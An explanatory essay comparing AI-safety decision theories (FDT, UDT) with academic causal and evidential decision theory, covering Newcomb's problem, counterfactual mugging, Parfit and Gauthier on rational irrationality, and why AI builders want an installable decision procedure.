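# Why AI-safety decision theorists and academic philosophers disagree about decision theory

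## The two communities and the decision theories they dispute

Normative decision theory studies how an ideally rational agent would choose when it does not know for certain what each option will lead to. Since 1969, philosophers in the field have argued over a family of puzzles about agents whose choices someone else can predict. Since about 2009, researchers who want to make advanced artificial intelligence safe have argued over the same puzzles, mostly outside universities and largely on internet forums. Many of them are at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They have built their own theories of rational choice, which most academic decision theorists reject or ignore. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill called this a long-running issue and noted that academics had said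 little about it in public.

### Expected utility

Both groups start from expected utility. An agent has several acts open to her, each act may lead to various outcomes, and a number, the outcome's utility, records how much she wants it. Utility is not money. Muehlhauser and a co-author (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, compare a sure million dollars with an even chance of three million. The gamble has the higher average payout, $1.5 million. But someone with no savings might put the utility of nothing at 0, of one million at 1,000 and of three million at 1,500, in which case the sure million is worth 1,000 to her and the gamble only 750. The rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the act with the highest total:

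EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. Nearly all the difficulty is in interpreting the word "supposing". Everyday choices don't require a precise interpretation, because the only things that vary with the act are the things it causes. In Newcomb's problem, the earlier prediction also varies with the act, even though the act doesn't cause it.

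### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if it predicted she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now will change the contents of box B.

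Count each dollar as one unit of utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational act is the one that would be the best news, measured by expected utility conditional on the act. So an evidential decision theorist reads "supposing a" as "given that I do a" and uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

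She takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing comes out ahead even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as its accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational act is the one with the best expected causal consequences. Taking box A cannot empty box B. A causal decision theorist therefore uses the same probability, p, that box B is full, whichever act she is considering:

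One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. The argument for two-boxing therefore uses dominance reasoning, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Everyone agrees that the principle needs a restriction. Muehlhauser and his co-author give the example of stealing a coat. The thief is better off with a coat than without one whether or not the police charge him, but this is a bad argument for theft because stealing makes a charge more likely. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the state does not depend on the act. The contents of box B do not depend causally on the agent's choice, but her choice is excellent evidence about them, and the two theories differ over which of these facts matters.

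If the predictor correctly predicts what a CDT agent will do, the agent finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent usually leaves with $1 million. Nozick put the problem to many people and found them almost evenly split, with many on each side thinking that the other half was "just being silly".

Philosophers worked out CDT in the decades that followed. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in 1978, used counterfactual conditionals, statements such as "if I were to take one box, box B would contain a million". David Lewis, in 1981, used what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete descriptions of how the things an agent cares about might depend on what she does. James Joyce gave the theory a book-length treatment in 1999, built around a representation theorem: a proof that one can describe anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms as maximising expected utility. In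 a later talk, Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, put CDT in Lewis's form:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter: box B is full whatever she does, and box B is empty whatever she does. Her act does not change the weight that either one gets.

Medical cases tend to make people favour CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because refraining wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. Ellery Eells replied on behalf of EDT that an agent who notices her own craving already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. This "tickle defence" is a problem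 for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes, since in some versions of Newcomb's problem the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes.

### The AI-safety line and functional decision theory

AI-safety work on decision theory grew up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky was a founder of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Forum members were soon discussing his unpublished "timeless decision theory". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, saw "little hope" that it would appear soon and posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August 2009. Within a week Yudkowsky replied with a list of his theory's main ideas, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and followed it with a full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

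These writers wanted a theory that one could build into a machine. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires work on decision theory, and that neither CDT nor EDT in its standard form describes an ideal procedure for such a system to approximate. Two years later MIRI addressed philosophers directly with *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). The paper proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever anything computes that function.

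Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both display 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other; they agree because both calculators compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they think it also holds between an agent and a good predictor, because the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides. When an FDT agent imagines her decision function returning "two boxes", she also imagines the model returning it and box B being empty. In Newcomb's problem she therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. (The paper mistakenly prints $999,000 for EDT's first figure.) In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so she holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes. Gibbard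 and Harper had thought that no rational agent could consistently both one-box and smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares adopt Joyce's point that CDT and EDT share an account of value but differ on the standpoint from which to judge an act. On this view, all the theories use the same expected-utility formula, with each putting in its own probability. Writing them side by side requires the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, which works on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Applying do(a) means setting the act to a, recomputing everything downstream, and leaving the rest unchanged. In the table, x is what the agent has observed and G is the graph.

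| Theory | Choose the act a that maximises | Probability in words |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(o ∣ x, a) × U(o) | How likely the outcome is, given what I have seen and given that I do a |
| CDT | Σ P(o ∣ x, do(a)) × U(o) | How likely the outcome is, given what I have seen, if I bring a about and only its effects change |
| FDT | Σ P(o ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o) | How likely the outcome is if my decision function returns a on the input x, with everything that depends on that output changing to match |

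FDT's graph must show what depends on the output of a mathematical function, as well as what causes what. If the function in fact returns "one box", it does so of logical necessity, so an agent who supposes that it returns "two boxes" is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles. Nobody has a settled method for drawing such a graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

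### Updateless decision theory

Dai, whose theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT), instead asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. The universe is something like a program that calls S at various points, including inside any predictor that simulates the agent. For each possible Y, the algorithm estimates how the whole program would run, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It has to estimate because it cannot work out everything that follows from the code it has. This problem is called logical uncertainty, and Dai used a placeholder for handling it that he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The theory is called "updateless" because the algorithm does no explicit Bayesian updating, meaning that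 it never eliminates the possible worlds that its observations rule out or redistributes their probability.

In 2010 Dai found a bug. His first version picks the best output for the input at hand. As he recalls in a comment on *UDT1.01* (2024), he had been assuming that the best overall strategy would fall out of this, and it need not. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers her $10 or $20, but also simulates what she would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent who works out her answer for heads alone may settle on $10, if she expects that on tails she would say $10. The remedy is to compare whole policies, a policy being a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Here there are four, and "$20 either way" is the best of them. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*,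 gives the formula for the corrected version:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E runs over the ways the world-programs might execute, and M(f, E) is the probability that they execute in that way if the algorithm follows f. The calculation uses no observation at all. The algorithm finds the best f once, and then does whatever f assigns to the input it receives. In the words of LessWrong's own reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, the optimal agent has the best policy "as estimated by its prior beliefs".

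Counterfactual mugging, a case that Vladimir Nesov posted to LessWrong in March 2009, shows how much difference this makes. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads. On the usual reading of the case, CDT and EDT agents both refuse because they know the coin landed heads, so paying earns them nothing. A UDT agent pays because she chooses the policy with the higher expected value before the toss. If the predictor never errs, the policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

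### Causes and correlations, acts and policies

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging raise different questions, which discussions often conflate. Newcomb's problem is about which connections between a choice and the rest of the world should count: only causal ones, all correlations, or some class in between, such as FDT's subjunctive dependence. Counterfactual mugging is about whether an agent should evaluate an act, given everything she now knows, or a policy, from the standpoint she had before she knew it.

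CDT and EDT disagree about causes and correlations, but both evaluate acts rather than policies, telling the agent to pick the best act given her present information. They therefore both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and they agree when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. UDT differs from both because it evaluates policies, though Dai stays closer to EDT on causes and correlations. FDT uses CDT's style of counterfactual. Its formula in the table ranges over acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version ranges over policies.

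It is easy to grasp only half of this. In a 2021 conversation that his colleague Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, MIRI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that someone can accept that she should choose as if for every copy of herself, and get the ordinary Newcomb's problem right by MIRI's standards, yet still be baffled by the transparent version. In that version, the predictor responds to what she would do on seeing a full box. Comparing policies is also distinct from being updateless, because an agent could compare policies while still using everything she has learned. Demski's example of a case where the two differ is again counterfactual mugging.

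### Divisions within each community, and people in both

People on each side also disagree among themselves. Bensinger describes CDT as dominant among working decision theorists, with EDT as its traditional rival, and EDT still has able academic defenders such as Arif Ahmed. Some philosophers criticize CDT but want to stay close to it. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples to CDT compelling and designs a new theory that stays as close to CDT as those counterexamples allow. MIRI also did not invent all of its ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares list the academic philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who had explored something like FDT.

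On the AI-safety side, Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and hopes to get by with conditional probabilities. Scott Garrabrant, another participant in the 2021 conversation, called EDT "obviously philosophically correct". He considered CDT uglier and said it gives the same answer in ideal conditions, but may be easier to adapt to other conditions. Demski thought people who had worked on the subject had settled only one point, that an agent controls the policy of everything that sufficiently resembles her. He said they were still debating whether to be updateless and which counterfactuals to use, and those debates continue. A forum post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests treating many of the disputed verdicts as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, outside decision theory proper.

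Several people belong to both communities. Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, who also took part in the 2021 conversation, trained as philosophers and were working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time. MacAskill counts himself among the academic decision theorists ("though I'm not much of a decision theorist"). Carl Shulman prompted him to write his critique for LessWrong, hoping it would help explain the disagreement. The academic philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote a paper on FDT with Soares. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, reviewed the 2017 paper on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

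The two communities dispute whether one-boxing is rational because one-boxers earn more, and how much to trust verdicts about imagined cases. Each has complained that the other misdescribes its theories. One has in mind an ideal reasoner, and the other a program running inside the world it reasons about. They publish in different places and have different standards for how precise a theory must be to count as a decision theory. Some people on both sides suspect that the theories answer different questions, one about what makes an act rational and the other about what procedure an agent should run.

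## The standard philosophical view: good dispositions can produce irrational acts

Most academic decision theorists accept that a rational agent will sometimes end up worse off than an irrational one, and they don't see this as a reason to revise their theories. Schwarz calls it "standard lore" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. To them, a decision theory assesses the acts open to an agent at the moment of choice. One can also assess her character, motives or dispositions, as MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, but the verdicts may differ, because a good disposition can lead to a bad act.

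The argument for this view is that an agent's past is already fixed when she asks what to do, so the answer has to be something she can still do. She might have had better options if she had been a different kind of person. That may be a reason to regret her character, or to change it before the next such choice, but it doesn't give her those options now. MacAskill states a principle in this spirit, Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her most. Both CDT and EDT satisfy this principle, and MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to.

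### Four cases

Schwarz begins with a case of blackmail in which Stormy finds out about Donald's indiscretion and asks him for hush money. If he refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, which is worse for him than paying, so under CDT he should pay. But Stormy asked only because she could foresee that he would pay. Had she known he was the kind of person who would expose her however much it hurt him, she would have left him alone.

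Schwarz then makes the case starker by supposing that the blackmailer wants a single payment of $1 and that exposure would ruin the victim. The victim is certain that he will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't build a reputation. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, so even someone who follows FDT might receive the demand. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

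In the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's confession has no effect on what her clone does, and it shortens her sentence either way, from one year to none if the clone stays silent and from ten years to five if the clone confesses. So according to CDT, she should confess. Two clones who reason like this serve five years each, while two with a disposition to stay silent would serve one year each.

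Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this puzzle is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The clone's silence corresponds to the million in Newcomb's problem because it is worth a great deal to Twinky, she can't affect it, and her own choice is good evidence about it.

When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the agent can see whether the predictor has left her the million. If it is there, she can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, or leave the thousand behind and get $1,000,000. If it isn't, she can take both boxes and get $1,000, or leave the thousand behind and get nothing. CDT tells her to take both boxes whatever she sees. Yet almost everyone disposed to take one box leaves with $1,000,000, while most people who take both leave with $1,000.

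The remaining case is from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he manages to stop the only other driver. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would only be a loss, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can see this, and he spends the night in the desert. A disposition to keep promises would have got him home. But according to CDT, the rational act for someone who has got home and cares only about his own interests is to keep the money.

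According to Parfit, the man in the desert couldn't simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He could make that decision only if he already believed that he sometimes acts against his own interests.

In three of these cases the agent knows everything that matters by the time she acts. The demand has arrived, the boxes are in plain view, or the journey is over. Guaranteed Payoffs then applies, and CDT and EDT agree. In the twin case, though, Twinky doesn't know what her clone will do, and EDT treats her silence as evidence that the clone will stay silent too. Given these prison sentences, under EDT she should stay silent if she thinks they are more than about 71% likely to choose alike. So an academic who rejects CDT in favour of EDT avoids only one of the four embarrassments, if they are embarrassments.

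### Rational irrationality

Parfit was writing about the Self-interest Theory, according to which each person's supremely rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible, and it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. His treatment of dispositions also applies to CDT. CDT includes no claim about what anyone should want, but like the Self-interest Theory, it evaluates acts one at a time by their expected effects.

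He grants that many people, probably most, would be worse off if they never acted against their own interests, but he denies that the theory therefore condemns itself. Under the theory, the disposition never to act against one's own interests is "supremely rational", but no one is required to have it. If you can acquire a different disposition that would make your life go better, acquiring it benefits you, and it would be irrational not to. Someone who stays as she is and suffers for it can't blame the theory, any more than a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate can blame the doctor. The same reasoning applies to CDT. Someone who could make herself trustworthy before driving into the desert has excellent causal reasons to do it, but according to CDT, it is still irrational for her to hand over the reward afterwards.

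Parfit uses a story to explain why a theory might advise people to make themselves act irrationally, odd as that may seem. He calls it "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is opening the safe, since the robber may kill the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

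Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit concludes that it can be irrational to act on a motive even when it was rational to acquire it and would be irrational to lose it. He calls this "rational irrationality". It follows that some people can't avoid acting irrationally. The man acts irrationally if he declines the drug, and if he takes it, he acts irrationally afterward. Parfit accepts this and thinks an acceptable theory can imply it.

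Philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say something similar about the money. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answered one-boxers who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. He replied that two-boxers never had the choice of getting a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. He wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", because the irrational act doesn't cause the reward.

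Two-boxers would have a stronger reply if one-boxers also had to admit that rational people can be predictably poorer because irrationality is rewarded. Lewis tried to construct a case that would force them to admit this, but couldn't. Suppose a predictor leaves a million only for people who are about to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, and tells them so. If one-boxing were irrational by that standard, it would be excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same goes for two-boxing. If neither choice were irrational, nobody would get a million, and one-boxing would be irrational after all because it gives up the extra thousand. Every version of the case is therefore contradictory. A one-boxer can consistently say that rational people are never predictably poorer in this way, and Lewis called the result a standoff. I think that is a real concession,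 because the claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality explains how a two-boxer can be poor and rational only to someone who already thinks that two-boxing is rational.

### Gauthier's alternative

David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares count among their predecessors, spent two decades arguing against this separation of acts from dispositions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition the agent is best off having. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he restated the idea in terms of ways of deliberating, using an example adapted from David Hume.

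Two farmers' crops ripen a week apart, and both would do better to harvest together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first needs his neighbour's help now and can offer his own later. But he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his harvest is in, returning the favour will take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer always does what will be best for him from that moment on, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and both harvest alone.

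Gauthier thinks the farmer is wrong about his reasons. The farmer would do better to give a sincere assurance and break it than to keep it, but he can't plan to do that, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it. The best whole course of action he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier thinks this is a sufficient reason for the farmer to help when the time comes.

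He then considers an objector, who "might be Derek Parfit", according to a footnote. The objector says the farmer should get himself to believe that returning the help is rational, even though the belief would be false. Gauthier thinks this objection rests on a supposed parallel between action and belief. A belief can be useful but false because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. The objector assumes that acts also have a standard independent of anyone's reasoning, which is whether the act makes the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to believe in such a standard. He evaluates ways of deliberating first. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

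This is the main point on which he and the standard view disagree. He argues that the objector's account makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, and that accepting this must be a mistake if another account avoids it. He is open about how far this argument gets him, and he doesn't accuse the objector of inconsistency.

### The toxin puzzle and resolute choice

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) isolates the problem with an imagined offer. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid.

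The reward here depends only on what you intend at midnight, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on what someone predicts you will do. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and that drinking will bring you only a day of pain. If you expect to act rationally, and drinking would be irrational, it is hard to see how you could form the intention to drink. Gauthier reports that Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. Gauthier disagrees, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

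Gauthier supports this by imagining that you could have someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire would accept this as proof of your intention, the million would be worth a miserable night. He argues that it would then be better to make up your mind to drink and skip the night on the couch. A defender of the standard view can agree that this would be better, if you could do it, but deny that drinking is therefore rational when the time comes, and Gauthier anticipates this reply.

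Edward McClennen reached a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which compares ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A sophisticated chooser foresees the temptation and considers only plans that she expects to carry out, so she gives up the million or pays for the couch. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she has adopted it. To defend resolute choice, McClennen had to reject separability, the principle that the rational choice at a late stage of a plan is whatever it would be if the agent had reached that stage without a plan. The standard view rests on this principle. Someone who woke up tomorrow afternoon with a million dollars, a vial of toxin and no memory of the offer would have no reason to drink, so by separability someone who had planned to drink has no reason to either.

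On Gauthier's 1994 account, an agent should honour a commitment only if she still expects to do better by honouring it than she would have done by making no commitment. Returning help with the harvest passes this test. Carrying out a failed threat normally doesn't, because the person who made it would have been better off not making it. Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence on these grounds. He later accepted carrying out a threat that belongs to a policy, provided that the policy still benefits the agent overall, but never a threat that would bring utter disaster on the person who carries it out.

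Gauthier's test can also prevent a worthwhile exchange, as he shows with an example. A farmer will end up with 5 if he gets no help. If he gets help and returns it, he has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and a 0.2 chance of ending up with 0. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so he would like to promise unconditionally to return the help. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without help, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. His neighbour can work this out and doesn't help, because a promise kept only in good luck is worth 8 to the neighbour and not helping is worth 9. A UDT agent would keep the promise even after bad luck, because she evaluates her policy from before the luck was known. Gauthier once defended a similar view but gave it up because it would require a person to knowingly follow a plan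 to disaster.

His own theory therefore also implies that rational people sometimes miss benefits that a different sort of person could obtain. He acknowledges this and concludes that no account of reasons can make an agent's life go best as judged from every point in time. This weakens his main argument, because if every theory is self-defeating in some cases, self-defeat alone can't refute the standard view. The remaining question is how much self-defeat to tolerate.

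### Parfit's reply

Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) answers Gauthier at length. Parfit finished it in 1994, in response to a different essay, so it addresses Gauthier's claim about dispositions, not his later claim about deliberation.

His main example goes back to *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses this to try to enslave the other. Her only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, so she does, reasonably expecting this to end the threats. Then the man with the bomb has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier's original principle was that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make your life go better.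 By that principle she should refuse to give him the coconut, even though refusing will kill her.

Gauthier at first accepted this. He later added that she must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition was good for her, so she need not act on it once the bomber makes his fatal threat. Parfit changes the story so that the disposition saved her life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for her overall, so even the amended principle implies that she should act on it and die. Gauthier could amend the principle again and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if it is good for the agent at the time of acting. But then he could no longer defend keeping the promises he set out to defend. Being trustworthy helps the hitchhiker while he is talking to the driver, but once he is home, the best disposition for him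 is one that lets him break his word, even if it lasts only long enough for him to do so.

Here Parfit succeeds without assuming the Self-interest Theory. He argues from Gauthier's own premises that the threat-ignorer should now try to lose her disposition. A higher-order disposition to drop any disposition that becomes disastrous would itself be advantageous, so on Gauthier's view it is rational to act on it.

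He also succeeds against the argument that people should accept Gauthier's theory because accepting it would be good for them. In its early form, the argument started from the Self-interest Theory and claimed that this theory implies we should believe Gauthier's. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that this faces a dilemma. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since they conflict, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. Dropping the Self-interest Theory from the premises doesn't help much, because the benefit of holding a belief is no evidence that the belief is true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is named Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

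In the coconut case, Parfit says in *Reasons and Persons* that refusing is irrational because the person who refuses knows that it will be disastrous for her and better for no one. He is applying a standard for acts, and Gauthier disputes that there is such a standard. Most readers will share Parfit's judgement, and Gauthier's eventual move towards it lends it some support, but a determined opponent could still reject it.

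The armed robbery example also shows less than it seems to. Gauthier had replied that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then achieves nothing by burning his own manuscripts, but Gauthier must call this rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition. Parfit describes such acts as unwelcome side-effects. Only the disposition is necessary for the policy to work, so one can endorse the policy without endorsing its side-effects.

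This argument is convincing about the manuscripts, because the robber is responding to the drug, but the driver in the desert is responding to whether the hitchhiker will pay. If the driver predicts this reliably enough, almost no hitchhikers get the ride and then keep the money, and it is no longer obvious that paying is a side-effect like burning a manuscript. Causal decision theorists will say that it still is, since paying doesn't cause the ride, but their opponents dispute that only causal connections matter. Parfit shows that *some* rational dispositions lead to irrational acts, but not that paying the driver is one of them.

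### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that the "irrational" choice has an apparent advantage in blackmail and the twin dilemma. He thinks this matters because situations with the same structure probably arise often and did so throughout human evolution. We might therefore expect evolution to have produced creatures that refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins. Schwarz thinks evolution could have done this without giving them a new decision theory, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he proposes keeping CDT and changing the agent's utilities instead.

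If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she will want to minimise the total. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent too and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. Schwarz says that silence becomes the dominant option, though with his numbers it is only weakly dominant, meaning never worse and sometimes better. If Twinky cared very slightly more about the clone than about herself, silence would be better in both cases. Similarly, if Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining both Stormy and himself to paying her, CDT recommends exposing her, and a blackmailer who knows this will not threaten him. Schwarz refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for a full account.

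The same treatment would work for the hitchhiker if he valued keeping his word more than the reward. It doesn't work for Newcomb's problem, whether the boxes are transparent or opaque. Schwarz's caring agent still takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. This doesn't trouble Schwarz, because he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

Gauthier had anticipated this kind of answer. He agreed that people who care about their neighbours, or about keeping their word, will do better in the harvest case than his retiring farmer. But he called it a "dodge" to change the situation so that helping has the best consequences, because he was asking what someone should do with the aims she actually has. Whether his complaint is fair depends on what the proposal is for. I think it explains why humans resist blackmail and keep promises better than FDT does, since people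 do feel pride and care about one another. But it offers nothing to someone whose aims are fixed and purely selfish. Schwarz concedes that such agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. He thinks this matters to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but it doesn't persuade him that refusing to pay the blackmailer his dollar is rational.

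## The AI-safety view: a decision theory is a rule for an agent to run

Schwarz grants that engineers must decide what kind of agent to build, but he doesn't think their answer determines which acts are rational. MIRI's researchers start from the engineers' problem. Someone who builds an agent has to decide how it will choose, and she can't leave this to the agent's judgement, because that judgement is part of what she is building.

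### Why a builder needs a theory

Soares and Fallenstein argue that builders can't learn enough about an AI system by testing it. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its programmers will meet situations that none of them tested or imagined, so the programmers need to understand why its way of choosing should lead to good decisions in those situations too.

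For Soares and Fallenstein, this understanding starts with an exact statement of what the best decision is. They want a procedure that takes a description of the world and of an agent in it, and returns the best action available to that agent. No computer could run this procedure, but any practical method of choosing approximates something, and they think a programmer who can't say what a method approximates probably isn't ready to write it.

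This is why the theories in this literature look like computer functions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can read EDT's formula as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about how to imagine each option, or as an algorithm that a person could follow and a programmer could install. Someone building an agent needs the last reading, which philosophers who want a standard for judging acts can ignore.

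### The argument from self-modification

Soares and Fallenstein use an example to challenge the hope that a system started with CDT would repair the theory's faults itself. Builders might hope for this because a capable system will have reasons to improve how it chooses. In the example, an agent will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

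At time 1, before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself. If it keeps CDT, it and its copy will both defect, and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the change, and the agent will get 2. Rewriting causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it.

Now suppose the agent misses this chance. At time 2 someone makes the copy, and at time 3 each agent can again rewrite itself. Neither can now affect the other, so CDT recommends defecting, as it did for Twinky. It therefore recommends that each agent leave its program alone, even though they are identical and will make the same decision. At time 4 they play, both defect, and each gets 1.

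At time 1, CDT lets the agent treat the copy's behaviour as depending on its choice. At time 3, CDT no longer allows this, though the agent still wants the same thing. So at time 1 an agent that follows CDT has reason to stop its later self from following CDT, and would pay to do so. Soares and Fallenstein call such a theory "unstable under reflection".

Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that expects a predictor to examine it next week will turn itself into a one-boxer today, because the change will cause the predictor to fill box B. But the agent has no such reason to change how it responds to predictions based on its old code, so the repair is only partial.

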